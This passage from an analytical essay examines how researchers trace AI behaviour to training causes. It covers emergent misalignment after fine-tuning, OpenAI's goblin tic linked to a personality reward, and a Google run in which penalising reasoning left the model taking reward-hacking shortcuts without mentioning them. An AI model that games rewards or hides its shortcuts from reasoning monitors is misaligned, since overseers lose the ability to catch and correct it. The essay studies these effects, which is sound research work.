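Even when training history does not predict behaviour, it can help researchers choose which components to test. Wang and colleagues had a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, too many to examine individually. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most on the test questions. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misconduct most. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

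The shortlist matters because it can raise the prior odds that a feature contributes to the misconduct. If ten of the 2.1 million features contribute, a feature picked at random has odds of about 1:210,000, and a steering experiment with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise its probability only to about 0.01%. If all ten are on the shortlist, a feature picked at random from it has odds of 1:99, and the same experiment would raise its probability to about 17%.

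Haseeb and Tahir used a similar comparison to look for attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a model with about three billion weights, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. On 168 questions about other subjects, the three copies gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. For each copy, the researchers looked for the five heads whose changed output did most to move the original model towards misalignment. They then replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's and tested the copies on nine questions, with these rates of misaligned answers:

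| Training data | No change | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads clearly mattered more than random heads from the same layers, although nine questions is a small test and some misconduct remained in every copy. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If each list had been a random draw from the 368 candidates, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been about one in a thousand. Part of the overlap may come from the method, since Haseeb and Tahir used the same pairs of answers, generated with the medical copy, for all three copies. If the overlap is real, finding that these heads contribute to a model's misconduct would not reveal which kind of advice it had trained on.

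The toxic persona feature must have existed before the fine-tuning, because adding it to the original GPT-4o had an effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned toxic characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers then strengthened them because such characters make wrong answers more probable. The steering experiments support the claim about what the feature does, but testing the claim about where it came from would require training a model on text without such characters.

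Measuring a model before fine-tuning can also improve predictions about the result. Saphra cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that how easily a feature can be extracted at the start of fine-tuning, together with the fine-tuning data, is more informative about later performance than examining the feature at the end. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict scores on particular misalignment questions from the model's activations on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning. A description of the data leaves out the model's state before fine-tuning, which may be one reason it predicts so badly alone.

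Comparing a model before and after training will miss a component that matters but did not change. Wang and colleagues also had an easy case, with a short period of fine-tuning and a fault they already knew how to detect. When they measured changes using only the fine-tuning examples, not the misconduct questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that had risen most, but they did not find out whether they could identify it by steering without a test for the fault. The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misconduct. Whether that is an early warning or a false alarm depends on how much more bad data the developer uses.

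## Two developers' explanations of unexpected behaviour

Wang and colleagues caused the misconduct they studied, so they knew which training data had led to it. A developer more often notices a strange habit first and then has to search through everything it did in training for the cause, as OpenAI did when its models kept mentioning goblins. Google had an easier problem with a small experimental model, because it already knew that it had applied a penalty in the wrong place and only needed to find out the effect.

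### A word that became more common

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

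ChatGPT produces so much text that a rise of 175% is unlikely to be due to chance. But some words are always becoming more common, and these two were on the list because somebody had already noticed them. The rise could also have come from the new model, a change in what users asked about, or goblins becoming popular online.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could then choose a personality called "Nerdy", which added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) telling the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, then, a Nerdy answer mentioned goblins far more often than any other answer did:

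(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as often

OpenAI argues that an internet fashion would have spread mentions of goblins more evenly across the model's answers. This rules out a fashion that affects all answers alike, but the model might also have learned from the internet that nerdy people talk about goblins. Two other explanations fit the concentration in the Nerdy personality just as well. The personality's prompt might have produced the goblins by itself, or people who chose the personality might have asked more about fantasy games.

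### Comparing scores on the same task

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

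Because both answers responded to the same task, neither folklore-related tasks nor users' interests can explain the difference. The reward may still have favoured playful writing in general, with goblins as a side effect, like the green balls in Sober's toy. That would matter to someone designing a better reward, but it does little to weaken OpenAI's explanation, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, along with everything in them.

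A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the probability of an answer by 1 + β(R − R̄), where R is its score, R̄ is the average score and β is a small number that sets the pace. If a share p of the answers mention goblins, one round changes that share by

Δp = β p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average score of answers with goblins and R₀ that of answers without them. If one answer in 1,000 mentions goblins at first and β(R₁ − R₀) is 0.01, about 13% of answers will mention them after 500 rounds. So a slight preference in the scoring can create a conspicuous habit. (In a real network, an update also affects answers to other prompts, which this formula ignores.)

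The formula depends on the size of the difference in scores, whereas OpenAI's 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with a positive difference in 16. If creatures had no effect on the reward, at least 16 of 21 differences would be positive about 1.3% of the time. This is good evidence that a reward favoured creatures if investigators singled it out beforehand, but weak evidence if they picked it as the most striking of fifty. The evidence about the Nerdy reward is somewhere in between, since the concentration of goblins had already made OpenAI suspect its personality training.

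Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements could help establish how much of the rise in goblins is due to the Nerdy reward.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt, so it does not by itself explain why other answers mentioned goblins. OpenAI therefore tracked how often answers mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The prompt cannot have directly caused the rise in answers given without it, and OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

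A second cause that affected all answers, such as another reward that slightly favoured whimsical language under every prompt, would also produce parallel rises. The comparison of scores counts against this explanation because the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out, but several weaker rewards together might have had a similar effect.

OpenAI also suggests a feedback loop. Some high-scoring answers mentioned goblins, and developers often reuse a model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Training on those answers would make the model mention goblins even more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

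The search shows how GPT-5.5 could have acquired the habit, but not that the examples came from answers the Nerdy reward had favoured. "Many" is hard to interpret without a comparison, because any large collection of answers will include some fairy tales. It would help to know whether goblins were more common in answers models wrote after the Nerdy training than before it.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did even without that personality. Neither the Nerdy prompt nor the people who chose it can explain this increase. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause. That explanation is plausible, but goblins would also have persisted if the Nerdy reward had never been their main cause, so their persistence gives little reason to prefer it to a second cause in training.

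### The missing retraining run

OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the suspected reward. It has direct evidence that the reward favoured goblins, and it is reasonable to conclude that the reward made them more common in Nerdy answers. The claim that they spread from Nerdy answers to all others has weaker support, and it is the claim that retraining would test best.

OpenAI could train branches with and without the Nerdy reward from a checkpoint saved just before the personality training, then count mentions of goblins in answers given without the Nerdy prompt. If mentions increased only in the branches with the reward, it would be hard to argue for a second cause. Another set of branches could keep the reward but leave the model's own answers out of the fine-tuning data, which would show how much the feedback loop contributed.

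### What a successful repair shows

To fix the behaviour, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5's training had begun too early to benefit from these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction for it to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

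If this instruction works, that is evidence that GPT-5.5 follows it. The instruction would suppress goblins equally well whether they came from a reward, fantasy novels or an internet trend.

Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The earlier percentages suggest a drop of about two thirds, if people who had used the personality afterwards saw goblins as often as everyone else. The drop is good evidence that the personality was producing many of the mentions at the time. But it doesn't help explain why the personality's prompt had that effect, which is the part of the explanation that involves the reward.

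OpenAI could have learned more from removing the reward if it had changed nothing else. Suppose the engineer who suspects the lighthouse reward is 69% sure it is the cause (odds of 20:9). She removes the reward and also deletes every lighthouse from the training data, and the next model hardly mentions lighthouses. She might expect this result 95% of the time if the reward was the cause and 90% if it wasn't, because the deletion should work either way. Her odds become 19:8.1, or 70%. If she had removed only the reward, she might have expected the same result 80% of the time if it was the cause and 10% if it wasn't. Her odds would have become 160:9, or 95%.

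A developer that wants to get rid of goblins quickly has good reason to make both changes at once, but the result is then only weak evidence for its explanation. A failed repair can also mislead, because the habit may survive in reused answers after the developer removes the reward that created it.

### A penalty on the wrong text

Google's case concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developer did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch such shortcuts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

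The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and "not part of any production model". During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

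It would be easy to read the 61% as a fall in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. But suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with those features of the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the figures would then be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

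On this assumption, admitted shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. Use of the terms could have declined faster than the admissions if the model used fewer each time, or stopped using them when it considered a shortcut and decided against it.

Counting silent shortcuts also requires recognising a shortcut from the solution alone. An honest solution that looks like a shortcut will probably count as a silent shortcut, because the model had nothing to admit. These false positives could make up much of the original 11.2%, but they would explain the increase only if they had become much more common during training.

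### Was the comparison controlled?

Comparing the start of a run with its end can't isolate the penalty's effect, because a model might also write less about a trick once it has become routine. Google therefore examined what it calls a "comparable run", made after it had removed the visibility of the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. If the two runs were otherwise alike, the trick becoming routine probably doesn't explain the 61% fall, and Google is right to count the comparison as evidence that the penalty caused it.

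The comparison provides less support for the claim that the penalty increased the share of silent shortcuts. In the second run, the model might have taken more shortcuts while talking about hacking just as much as before, and the silent share could then have risen there too. Attributing the rise from 11.2% to 36.4% to the penalty requires the same two percentages for the second run.

Comparable runs may still differ in ways other than the change being studied. Google analysed an existing run instead of designing an experiment, and engineers who discover a mistake may fix other things before they train again. Comparing one run with another also can't rule out an effect of the random seed, although a fall of 61% seems large for that. Still, the claim about words was already likely before the comparison, because a penalty on mentions of hacking directly discourages the model from writing them.

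### Searching for a cause and searching for an effect

OpenAI started from an effect and had to consider many possible causes, each with low prior odds, while Google started from a recorded cause and asked about an effect that one might have predicted. Google also had something close to a control, so its claim that the penalty reduced talk of hacking is better supported than OpenAI's claim that the Nerdy reward spread mentions of goblins to all kinds of answers. But OpenAI studied the models people were using, whereas Google has to generalize from a small run to larger ones. OpenAI's account also draws on user traffic, reward scores and fine-tuning data, which have partly different weaknesses. The account does not need to identify a component that produces the mentions of goblins, and it does not identify one.

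In both cases, describing what the developer meant to do would have been misleading. Google did not mean to penalise the reasoning, and OpenAI did not know that it was rewarding references to creatures. Records of what happened in training were much more useful. They also have an advantage over later recollections, because the people who stored the scores were not trying to support a theory about goblins. But a report based on accurate records can still be selective, because employees later chose which words, rewards and runs to examine and which results to publish.

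### What outsiders could find out

Outsiders learned of the goblin problem slightly before OpenAI explained it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI had posted the Codex instructions, which included the ban on goblins twice, on GitHub earlier that week. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that developers usually keep such prompts as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the ban. He was right about the model's habit, but the prompt didn't show that a personality reward was involved.

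OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the ban, so anyone with access can compare GPT-5.5's answers with and without it. Outsiders cannot test the claim about the reward this way.

Outside researchers can do more with an open model. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for reward seekers, models that come to aim at whatever produces their reward instead of at the intended task. The test takes checkpoints from different points in reinforcement learning, fine-tunes them on documents about what the grader likes and what some other authority likes, and measures which of the two the model tries to please. Because the developer of Olmo 3 has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, vigji (2026) could try the test independently in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the original finding, because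 Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training history. Vigji released the code and test outputs, so others can check the result.

Outsiders have to rely on a few percentages that the developers chose to report when assessing the explanations of the goblins and the misplaced penalty. There is no particular reason to think those numbers are false, though Google's example supports its existing preference for not penalising what models write in their reasoning. An auditor could test both explanations further without seeing all the training data. She could ask OpenAI for the number of datasets and the average difference in scores for every reward it compared, and ask Google for the settings of both runs and the share of silent shortcuts in each.
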